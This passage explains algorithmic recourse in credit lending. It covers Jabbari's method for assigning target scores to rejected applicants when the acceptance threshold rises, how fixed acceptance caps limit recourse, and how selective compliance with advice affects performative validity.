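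Jabbari's method chooses which rejected people should receive advice and what score each should aim for, anticipating how the threshold will rise. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, individual targets could get more of the rejected people accepted, but required more effort. A common target often achieved low to medium success rates with less effort. No method can remove the limit on how many applicants are accepted. If a lender accepts 20% of applicants, at most a quarter of the other 80% can get in, and only by displacing everyone who was accepted before. Even if all the applicants become more creditworthy, the number of loans can stay the same.

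Jabbari, like König and colleagues, assumes that people follow the advice they receive. Performative validity still holds if a random half of them ignore it, because the definition already covers every mix of old and new records. Selective compliance can change the result. In the degree example, if only people with autonomy above 0.45 managed to finish the degree, all of them would become qualified and the refitted model would keep accepting degree holders. When places are limited, the number of people who follow the advice also matters. If the lender raises its targets because it expects many people to act and few do, those few will have done more than they needed to.
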